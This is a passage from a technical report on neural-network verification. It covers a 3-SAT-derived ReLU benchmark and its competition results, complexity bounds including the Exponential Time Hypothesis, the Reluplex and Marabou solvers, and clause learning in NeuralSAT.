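On these networks, a verifier that splits on neurons is in effect a SAT solver that solves a linear program at every step. If the neuron for x is inactive, y₂ ≤ 0 forces x to be 0; if it is active, x must be 1. Each split therefore sets one true/false variable, just like a guess in a SAT solver. The linear program also makes some of the deductions a SAT solver would make. It requires l₁ + l₂ + l₃ ≥ 1 for each clause, so once two literals are false, the third has to be true.

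### The SAT ReLU benchmark

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned this idea into a test for VNN-COMP because verifiers may contain bugs. On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answer, so if every tool wrongly reports a property as proved, the error goes unnoticed. A network built from a formula whose answer is already known avoids this problem.

Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, each with v variables (2 to 100) and c clauses (v to 5v). Each formula becomes a fully connected network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. One part of the network evaluates the formula and the other rejects fractional inputs. The query is whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The time limits total 2.8 hours, or about 100 seconds per query.

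Four of the tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100:

| Tool | Unsatisfiable cases proved (of 50) | Counterexamples found (of 50) | Answers marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
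| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

ACT, NNV, n2v and SobolBox found nearly every counterexample but produced only one proof between them. This is the difference between NP and coNP in practice. SobolBox, for example, has a mode for true/false inputs that rounds its sample points and searches among them. This search can find a solution but can't show that none exists, so SobolBox never reports "unsatisfiable" in this mode.

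NeuralSAT learns conflict clauses as a SAT solver does, which seems well suited to this benchmark. α,β-CROWN, Bright and Vibecheck did equally well, so clause learning can't be essential at this size. All three can pass work to a MILP solver, for which these queries would be ordinary 0/1 problems with at most 100 actual decisions.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack followed by bound propagation and never splits. It got 31 of the 50 unsatisfiable cases right, even though no sound method can prove any of them without splitting if the benchmark's networks match the construction above. The best bounds it could compute, y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, are exactly on the edge of the forbidden region, where a tiny rounding error is enough to produce a false "proof". That could also explain its 14 incorrect answers. Agate's 42 incorrect answers came from a late bug that corrupted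 the counterexamples it wrote out.

A hundred variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so a perfect score shows that a tool can prune the search instead of trying every case. But random 3-SAT formulas of this size are easy for a modern SAT solver. Random formulas are usually hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where they switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, and even then they only become difficult for a solver at several hundred variables. The benchmark may also fall short of its own limits of 100 variables and 500 clauses, because its largest network has about 35,000 parameters, roughly half of what a formula of that size would require.

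The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes trained networks difficult to verify. There is only one hidden layer, so bounds can't loosen from one layer to the next, and there are no convolutions or smooth activation functions. The benchmark is useful for testing a tool for bugs and for basic logical search, but its results poorly predict how the tool will perform on an image classifier.

### Worst cases and trained networks

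NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of each size. In a network built from a formula, the phases act as independent logical choices because the network's designer chose the weights for that purpose. Ordinary training doesn't choose weights this way, and queries about trained networks can be much easier. The ACAS Xu proofs by Katz and colleagues, for example, needed only a tiny fraction of the worst-case number of splits.

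Trained networks can also be hard to verify, even without a hidden puzzle. ReluSplitter, a program behind another of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, and the same property becomes harder to verify. So the difficulty depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that hard cases survive random noise in the parameters, so the hardness doesn't rely on finely tuned weights such as the exact 2 and −1 in ReLU(2x − 1).

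Approximate answers are also hard to compute in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Incomplete verifiers are fast because they don't guarantee how tight their bounds will be.

### Networks with few inputs

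The 3-SAT construction needs one input per variable, whereas an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. With few inputs, most combinations of phases cannot occur. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs. Each ReLU changes phase along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 1,000 lines cut a plane into at most 500,501 regions. All the phases are fixed within a region, so solving one linear program per region settles the query. That takes about half a million linear programs, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if every combination of phases had to be checked.

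A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs each has on the order of n^(hd) regions. This is polynomial in n for fixed d and h, but the exponent hd grows quickly. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, the estimate is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ regions. That is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, but still too many to check one by one.

It would be much better to have an algorithm whose running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. The function could be enormous, but adding inputs would not raise the power. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Deciding whether a ReLU network with a single hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output is fixed-parameter tractable. Whether verification is too was an open problem in 2025.

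Froese and colleagues showed that verification almost certainly has no fixed-parameter algorithm when the parameter is the number of inputs. They started from a graph problem in which each vertex has one of k colours and the task is to find k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. They translated this into verifying a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore give one for this clique problem, which researchers have long believed impossible. This makes verification W[1]-hard with one hidden layer. With h hidden layers it is W[h]-hard, and the higher levels of this scale are presumably harder still.

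Verification is also NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) suggests why. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each further application doubles the number of linear pieces, so 30 layers of two ReLUs each produce about a billion pieces.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues went further and concluded that checking every region is essentially the best possible method. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than 0. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find cliques of size k in a graph with n vertices much faster than by trying all n^k sets of vertices. Because the clique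 problem can be translated into networks, the same limit would apply to verification.

The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced a refutation found by its model, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published a day later, gives another, also found by a model and formalised in the proof checker Lean. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to a power of order

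n · log log n / √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c.

Checking every region may still be essentially optimal, but the support for that claim is therefore gone, and a faster method is no longer ruled out. The refutation doesn't itself give a faster method, because rewriting a verification query as 3-SAT adds many variables for the arithmetic, which can cancel any gain. NP-completeness is unaffected, and so is W[1]-hardness, which is proved by translating one problem into another without assuming the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis was a strong reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm.

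The new algorithm will not speed up any solver either. The fraction shrinks so slowly that, ignoring constants, it is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the algorithm's parameters, it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the clause-learning search in today's SAT solvers.

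## Reluplex and Marabou: a linear-programming solver extended to ReLUs

No known method is fast on every network, so practical solvers try to split on as few ReLUs as possible. Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, does this by delaying splits. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, even if they violate some ReLU constraints. It then fixes the violated ReLU constraints one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only if its constraint keeps being violated. The name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", the linear-programming algorithm Reluplex is based on.

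### The simplex method

Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. It also keeps a list of equations, called the tableau, each expressing one variable as a weighted sum of others. The variables on the left-hand sides are basic, and the rest are non-basic. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly and then recalculate the basic ones, so the equations always hold and the only possible violation is a value outside its bounds.

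To change the value of a basic variable, the solver has to pivot, which means rearranging an equation to swap that variable with a non-basic one. For example, s = x + y becomes x = s − y, after which s is non-basic and the solver can change it. The solver can only swap s with a variable whose own bounds let it change in the direction needed. If the equation has no such variable, the constraints have no solution.

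One of the contradictions in the earlier SMT example came from the constraints x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1. Simplex introduces a variable s = x + y with an upper bound of −1 and starts with every variable at 0, so s is above its bound. Lowering s would require lowering x or y, but both are already at their lower bounds, so the solver reports that there is no solution.

Simplex normally has a second stage, which starts from a solution and improves it until some quantity is as large or small as possible. Reluplex leaves this stage out because a yes-or-no query doesn't need it.

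### The Reluplex rules

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, z and a, and keeps a list of the pairs that must satisfy a = max(0, z). In the tableau these are ordinary variables, so a pair can be inconsistent for a while, with z = 0 and a = 0.5, for instance. Reluplex keeps the simplex rules for restoring bounds and for detecting that there is no solution. It adds five rules:

| Rule | When it applies | What the solver does |
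|---|---|---|
| Update_b | the pair is inconsistent, z is non-basic and a is not negative | sets z to the value of a |
| Update_f | the pair is inconsistent and a is non-basic | sets a to max(0, z) |
| PivotForRelu | z or a is basic | pivots, so that an update becomes possible |
| ReluSplit | the bounds on z allow both phases | tries z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases |
| ReluSuccess | all bounds hold and all pairs are consistent | answers "satisfiable" |

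The rules don't fix an order, but Katz and colleagues always restored the bounds before repairing a ReLU. A repair could push other variables out of bounds, which simplex then had to correct before the next repair. They counted the repairs to each ReLU and split on it when the count reached five, a number they chose by experiment. This limit also guarantees that the procedure ends, because there are finitely many ReLUs and each can be repaired only a few times before a split settles its phase.

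### A run on a tiny network

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on the two-neuron network from the start of this report, whose output y is the absolute value of its input x. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The linear constraints are z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = a₁ + a₂. Reluplex adds a helper variable for each equation, such as e = z₁ − x, and sets both of its bounds to 0. If z₁ and x differ, e is out of bounds and simplex tries to correct it.

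| Step | x | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ a₁ + a₂ |
| raise a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | first ReLU: a₁ should be 0 |
| raise z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₁ ≠ x |
| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z₂ ≠ −x |
| lower z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

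The solver has found the input x = 0.5 without choosing a phase for either neuron. One of the five steps, raising z₁, repaired a ReLU, and the other four were ordinary simplex steps.

After the third row, the solver could instead have repaired the first ReLU by lowering a₁ back to 0. Since y must be at least 0.5, a₂ would then have to rise to 0.5, which would make the second ReLU wrong. Raising z₂ to match would require x = −0.5, which is outside the allowed range, so simplex would put z₂ back to 0 and the second ReLU would be wrong again. The solver could repeat this loop until it reached the limit and split the second ReLU into two cases. The case z₂ ≥ 0 has no solution, because it forces x, and therefore y, to be 0. The case z₂ ≤ 0 forces a₂ to be 0 and leads to x = 0.5 as before.

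### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

The loop can't occur if the solver computes bounds first. x lies between 0 and 1, and z₂ = −x is therefore at most 0, so the second ReLU is inactive and a₂ = 0. Similarly, z₁ is at least 0, so the first ReLU is active. Both ReLUs are now linear equations, so simplex alone can solve the problem.

Reluplex derives such bounds from the tableau throughout the search. It computes an upper bound on a basic variable by adding up the largest value each term in the variable's equation can take, and a lower bound by adding up the smallest. This is interval arithmetic again, but each pivot rewrites the equations as new combinations of the original ones, which can give tighter bounds than any earlier combination. After each split, Reluplex uses the same rules to update the bounds on other neurons.

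If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current case is impossible and the solver backtracks, sometimes undoing several splits at once. For example, if the contradiction follows from the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the last three without exploring their other cases.

Linear-programming solvers often tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. Katz and colleagues found it worth the time here, because the solver doesn't need to split on a ReLU once tighter bounds have settled it. They tightened one variable's bounds after every pivot, and tightened bounds using the whole tableau every few thousand pivots.

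Floating-point arithmetic saved more time, because a large network can need millions of pivots and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots, the program measured its accumulated rounding error against the original equations and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded one millionth.

### The 2017 evaluation

In their first experiment, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi on two ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple queries, all satisfiable, about whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Each solver had four hours per query.

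| Solver | Solved (of 8) | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4, Z3 | 0 | |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi's logs showed that it finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting and timed out whenever it had to split.

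The comparison put Gurobi at a disadvantage because its encoding used one very large constant for every ReLU instead of computed bounds. Reluplex also did better in Bunel and colleagues' fairer test, so its advantage was real, but this experiment probably exaggerated it. Every query had a solution, so the experiment also didn't test how well the solvers prove properties.

The main experiment did test proofs. It covered ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some of them on a single network:

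| Property | Networks | Result | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 h 40 min |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 38 min |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 11 min |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 5 min |
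| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 h |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 h |
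| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h |

Reluplex solved 166 of the 171 queries in about ten days in total. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Each network has 300 ReLUs, but the deepest chain of nested splits was 69 for property 8 and averaged 22 for property 3.

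The size of the input region explains much of the variation in time. Property 3 covers a small region, whereas property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, allows every direction and heading and very wide ranges of distance and speed. The robustness tests show the same effect on a single network. At one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per input altered the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds (about four hours), about 2,400 times as long.

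Katz and colleagues also described a stronger property, global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two nearby inputs, not only those near one chosen point. To check it, the solver has to handle two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it can't limit its search to a small region of inputs. The researchers could prove global robustness only for small networks.

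All these times are now out of date. Ladner and colleagues report that the fastest tools at VNN-COMP 2026 proved many ACAS Xu queries in one to five seconds each.

### Marabou

Largely the same group rewrote Reluplex from scratch as Marabou, which appeared in 2019. Reluplex had relied on an external linear-programming library, and passing the problem back and forth slowed it down, so Marabou has its own simplex engine. Marabou kept the lazy repairs but added a kind of reasoning that Reluplex lacked.

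Reluplex treats the network as a collection of separate equations. Marabou also stores which neuron feeds which, and uses this to carry formulas as well as numerical bounds from layer to layer. Suppose x₁ lies between 2 and 3, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both of these values lie between 1 and 4, so both neurons are active. A neuron in the next layer receives the sum of their outputs minus 3. Interval arithmetic puts this between −1 and 5, which leaves the neuron unstable. Adding the formulas and subtracting 3 gives 2x₁ − 3, which lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always active and the solver never has to split on it.

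Marabou 2.0, the 2024 version, offers seven such analyses. The default, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, also handles unstable neurons by placing one straight line above the ReLU and another below it. Wu and colleagues run this analysis at every new state of the search, using the latest bounds, and pass the results directly back to the solver.

Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, call this method Split-and-Conquer. The solver first tries a query with a short time limit. If time runs out, it splits the query into parts, gives each part a longer limit, and puts them in a queue for idle processors to take. Attempts that time out are wasted work, but they make up less than a quarter of all attempts on an unsatisfiable query if each split produces four parts and the solver starts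 with at least four.

The solver can split either the range of an input or the phases of a ReLU. As with BaBSB, splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, so Marabou 2.0 does this by default only when the network has ten or fewer.

The choice of which ReLU to cut on affects how evenly the work is divided. If one choice gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, two processors working in parallel finish in 300 seconds. If another gives parts that take 150 and 160, they finish in 160, although the total work is the same. To estimate the balance with little computation, the 2020 paper uses polarity, (l + u)/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on z. With bounds of −1 and 9, polarity is 0.8, and the active case will probably be much harder than the inactive one. A polarity near 0 suggests that the two cases are similarly difficult.

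In 2019 tests on ACAS Xu, Marabou running on four processor cores was generally slower than ReluVal, a competing verifier that relied on propagating formulas and splitting inputs. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average and solved every query within two hours.

### Minimising the total error

In Reluplex, correcting a ReLU can break the linear constraints, and restoring them can undo the correction, as happens in the tiny network's loop. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) replaces these repairs with a search that always satisfies the linear constraints and tries to reduce the total error of the ReLUs.

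They define the error of one ReLU as

min(a − z, a)

The first term is the error if the neuron is active, when a should equal z, and the second is the error if it is inactive, when a should be 0. The triangle relaxation keeps both terms nonnegative. The sum of the errors over all ReLUs, called the sum of infeasibilities, is therefore zero exactly when every ReLU is correct, which means the solver has found a real counterexample.

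Take again the network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let outputs of 2 or more be forbidden. The relaxed problem accepts x₁ = x₂ = 0 with a₁ = a₂ = 1, although both ReLUs should output 0. The total error is 2. If the solver treats both neurons as active, the error becomes

(a₁ − z₁) + (a₂ − z₂) = y − 2x₁

This expression is linear, so the second stage of simplex can minimise it. The minimum is 0, at x₁ = 1 and y = 2, and any such point is a counterexample. One optimisation moves all the variables together to a correct solution, whereas Reluplex would have adjusted them one by one.

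If only outputs of 2.5 or more are forbidden, the smallest error is 0.5 when at least one neuron is treated as active and 2.5 when both are treated as inactive. No choice reaches zero, so there is no counterexample and the property holds.

Larger networks have too many such choices to try them all, so the procedure, named DeepSoI, samples them at random. It starts with the phases that match the current relaxed solution, switches one ReLU picked at random, and minimises the error again. It keeps the switch if the error falls, and may keep it even if the error rises, with a probability that shrinks quickly as the increase grows. Accepting some increases lets it escape dead ends. After two rejected switches it stops sampling and splits, usually on the ReLU whose switches have changed the error most.

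Wu and Zeljić's group tested DeepSoI on 990 queries about networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Some networks classified digits, small photographs or traffic signs, and others estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit.

| Method | Solved (of 990) |
|---|---|
| Splitting with the triangle relaxation only | 463 |
| The same, with DeepSoI | 711 |
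| DeepSoI with its own rule for choosing splits | 730 |
| Mixed-integer encoding in Gurobi | 673 |
| ERAN, a verifier combining bound propagation with Gurobi | 663 |

The first two rows use the same starting bounds and the same rule for choosing splits, so the 248 extra queries come from DeepSoI. DeepSoI solved more queries than ERAN in total, but ERAN solved more when the time limit was under 30 seconds, since DeepSoI spends longer on each state of the search. Running two versions of DeepSoI in parallel gave a clear lead over ERAN on queries with a counterexample, as you'd expect from a method that steers towards solutions. Most unsatisfiable queries were easy for both. The mixed-integer encoding also did better than DeepSoI on some of the smaller networks. The test left out verifiers that run on graphics processors, because Marabou doesn't run on them.

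### What changed in Marabou 2.0

DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex procedure as Marabou's default. According to the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues, it consistently does better in practice and, unlike Reluplex, is guaranteed to find a solution eventually through random search if one exists. The guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes, so the solver still needs splits, especially to prove that no solution exists.

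Splits themselves now take less computation. Earlier versions added equations to the tableau for each case and then had to recompute the tableau. Marabou 2.0 adds a variable s = a − z for every ReLU at the start, with a lower bound of 0. The solver can then make the neuron active just by lowering the upper bound of s to 0, or inactive by lowering the upper bound of a to 0. This change cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half.

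The first version handled only ReLU and max-pooling. The 2024 version accepts about ten more functions. It can split the problem into exact cases for functions made of straight pieces, such as absolute value, sign and rounding. For the smooth S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh, it starts with a loose approximation and refines it wherever a false counterexample appears. For softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, it has only a relaxation, so some queries will end without an answer.

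Users can also write their own constraints, which lets Marabou check properties that involve more than a single run of one network. In one study, researchers checked whether a navigation robot could get stuck in a loop. They chained several copies of its control network, one for each time step, and required the last position to equal the first. Marabou found loops where gradient-based searches found none, and some of these loops also occurred on the real robot.

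Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The change in speed varied a lot between queries. One robot-loop query went from 1,763 seconds to half a second, while another went from 17 seconds to 71. Marabou can also produce proof certificates, which *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced, and in 2024 its developers were adding clause learning.

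*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the original Reluplex and applies it to a digit classifier with convolutional layers, but runs the solver only on the fully connected layers at the end. It then works backwards from any counterexample to an image. The tool can produce misclassified images for retraining, but it is of limited use for verification because a proof covers only small changes to the values entering those last layers, not small changes to the image. Marabou already accepts whole convolutional networks.

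### Where the method slows down

This kind of solver must solve at least one linear program in most search states. The programs grow with the network, and each unstable neuron can double the number of states. In the 2022 tests, the best DeepSoI configuration solved 70 of 90 queries about a digit network with 512 ReLUs, but only 31 of 90 about one with 1,024 and 35 of 90 about one with 1,536.

The number of ReLUs alone is still a poor guide to how hard a query is. The same configuration solved all 90 queries about a traffic-sign network with 2,784 ReLUs. Those queries involved haze over the image, with only the strength of the haze varying, while the digit queries let every pixel vary separately. Far fewer ReLUs can change phase along a single line of inputs, which is probably why the larger network was easier.

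Hardware also limits Marabou. It runs simplex on CPUs, as a long series of pivots that each depend on the previous one. Propagating bounds through a network, by contrast, is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou came second and was the highest-ranked tool that didn't use a GPU. It solved 594 queries to α,β-CROWN's 721, and the gap was widest on the larger networks. The Marabou team entered the same version the following year, as shown by the commit number in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The team planned to use GPUs for the bound analyses but not for simplex.

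## Learning from dead ends: clause learning over ReLU phases

When Marabou proves that one branch of its search contains no counterexample, it keeps nothing from the proof. The proof may have depended on only two or three of the phases chosen so far. If so, the same combination can recur in many other branches, and the solver has to refute it every time. SAT solvers avoid this repetition through clause learning (CDCL), which records each dead end as a conflict clause. Several groups have built verifiers that do the same with ReLU phases. Most of them report large speed-ups, but few of their experiments separate the effect of learning from that of other changes.

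### Phases as true/false variables

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, present NeuralSAT, a verifier that divides the work much as Ehlers's Planet does. A SAT solver chooses the phases, using one variable per ReLU that is true if the neuron is active, and a theory solver checks the arithmetic. The initial formula contains only clauses such as "v₁ or not v₁", which are always true. The clauses of an ordinary SAT problem contain all the information, but here it is in the network's weights, so the SAT solver cannot rule out any choice of phases until the theory solver rejects one.

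NeuralSAT's theory solver first writes the neurons with fixed phases as linear equations, leaves out the undecided ReLUs, and uses an LP solver to check whether the constraints have a solution. If they do, it propagates bounds through the whole network, usually on a GPU, and checks whether the output can still reach the forbidden region. The choice of phases fails if either test rules out a counterexample. Otherwise, the theory solver uses the new bounds to fix every undecided neuron that has only one phase left. Duong and colleagues found that searching for every such consequence took only about 4% extra time on average, although SMT researchers generally consider it inefficient.

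Their own two-neuron example shows how this last step saves a split. Let x₁ lie between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, with

z₁ = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, y = −ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 1.

The property is that y is never positive. NeuralSAT tries the second neuron as inactive, finds that y is at most −1, and learns that this neuron must be active in any counterexample. That requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which makes z₁ at least 0.5, so the solver can infer that the first neuron is active too, without guessing its phase. With both phases known, the LP solver finds no counterexample and the proof is complete.

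### Three dead ends in the two-neuron network

The network used earlier to explain encodings, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, needs one more guess. If outputs of 2.5 or more are forbidden, the search goes as follows:

| Phases fixed so far | Largest y in the relaxed problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | try neuron 1 inactive |
| neuron 1 inactive | 2 | dead end; learn "neuron 1 is active" |
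| neuron 1 active | 3 | try neuron 2 inactive |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | dead end; learn "neuron 2 is active" |
| both active | 2 | dead end with no guess left to change: unsatisfiable |

The search has three leaves instead of four, but the mixed-integer search closed the same three cases without learning, so the clauses save no work here. They help when the solver would otherwise reach the same dead end more than once.

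Suppose the network has a third neuron that receives x₂ and adds a tenth of its output to y. It can raise y by at most 0.1, so the largest values in the three dead ends become 2.1 and the property still holds. The solver first makes neuron 3 active, then tries neuron 1 as inactive and reaches a dead end. The simplest clause it can learn, "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 1 is active", forbids exactly this pair of choices. The clause is correct but useless, because neuron 1 is active in the rest of the current branch and neuron 3 is inactive in the other branch, so the clause already holds everywhere the solver still has to search. The solver will reach three dead ends for each phase of neuron 3, six in total.

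However, the dead end did not depend on neuron 3, so the shorter clause "neuron 1 is active" is also correct, and it applies in both branches. With this clause and the matching one for neuron 2, the solver needs to reach only three dead ends. If it had first split on ten such irrelevant neurons, it would reach 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 dead ends with the long clauses and still only three with the short ones.

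*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same holds for search trees in general. Any two branches of a tree disagree on at least one phase, so a clause that lists every choice leading to one dead end can't prune anything else in that tree. To be useful, the clause has to leave out some of those choices, or the solver has to apply it in a different tree.

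### Resolution and restarts in NeuralSAT

SAT solvers shorten clauses by recording why each variable got its value. Suppose NeuralSAT has already learned four facts:

- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are never both active.

The solver's third guess made neuron 5 inactive, and its sixth makes neuron 1 active. The first three facts then force neurons 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which contradicts the fourth. The solver traces the contradiction back through the facts and finds that it depends only on the third and sixth guesses. It therefore learns "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active", undoes the last three guesses, and immediately sets neuron 1 to inactive. It doesn't need to try other values for the fourth and fifth guesses, because they didn't contribute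 to the contradiction.

This method, called resolution, works on contradictions between clauses. When bound propagation closes a case, the record doesn't show which phases the bounds needed, and the 2023 algorithm has no separate step to find out. In the largest network tested, with 62,464 neurons, clauses contain 16 phases on average. Duong and colleagues note that one such clause excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of phases, and take this as evidence that learning helps on large networks. But any verifier that closes a branch 16 splits deep excludes just as many without learning. The gain depends on how many of those combinations the solver would otherwise have visited again.

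NeuralSAT also restarts after 300 search states or 50 seconds. It discards the search tree and begins again with a different order of splits, but keeps the learned clauses. Because the new tree divides the problem differently, even long clauses from the old tree can prune it.

To test this, Duong and colleagues used 60 robustness queries on image classifiers, after removing any that two leading verifiers could solve within 20 seconds. With up to three restarts and 30 minutes per query, NeuralSAT proved 58 of them, 20 more than without restarts. The median number of guesses fell by 9%. Both versions learned clauses, so the test measures only the effect of restarts. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little for a verifier without clause learning, but they didn't test this, and a new order of splits can help by itself if the first order was bad. α,β-CROWN, which did not use CDCL,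 proved all 60.

Later experiments point to other sources of speed. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) added neuron stabilisation and a parallel search that can process thousands of states at once. Stabilisation picks undecided neurons with a bound close to zero and tightens that bound by solving a small optimisation problem for each neuron. In one example, this raises a neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, which makes the neuron stable. The new bounds depend on the phases fixed so far, so a neuron can be stable in one part of the search and unstable in another.

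They tested combinations of these features on 51 hard queries about digit classifiers, with 15 minutes for each:

| Version (all learn clauses) | Queries solved (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Original NeuralSAT | 4 |
| With stabilisation | 6 |
| With parallel search | 14 |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 |
| With all three | 48 |

Stabilisation and parallel search work well together because stabilisation narrows the tree, which lets parallel search cover more of it at each step. Restarts, added last, raise the number of solved queries by another ten. Clause learning alone was not enough, since the original version had it and solved only four. α,β-CROWN solved 40 and a similar tool, MN-BaB, solved 20, but the selection was unfair to both because the researchers had removed every query that either could solve within 200 seconds.

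*NeuralSAT*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes the current version, which combines all these features. For small fully connected ReLU networks, the solver first tries a mixed-integer encoding and begins the clause-learning search only if that fails. On 2,058 competition queries, it proved 1,296 properties and found 981 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,298 and found 982. NeuralSAT used the same settings for every benchmark, whereas α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned theirs for each one. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN did much worse and solved only 61% of the ACAS Xu queries, all of which NeuralSAT and the tuned α,β-CROWN solved.

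### Shortening clauses with more linear programs

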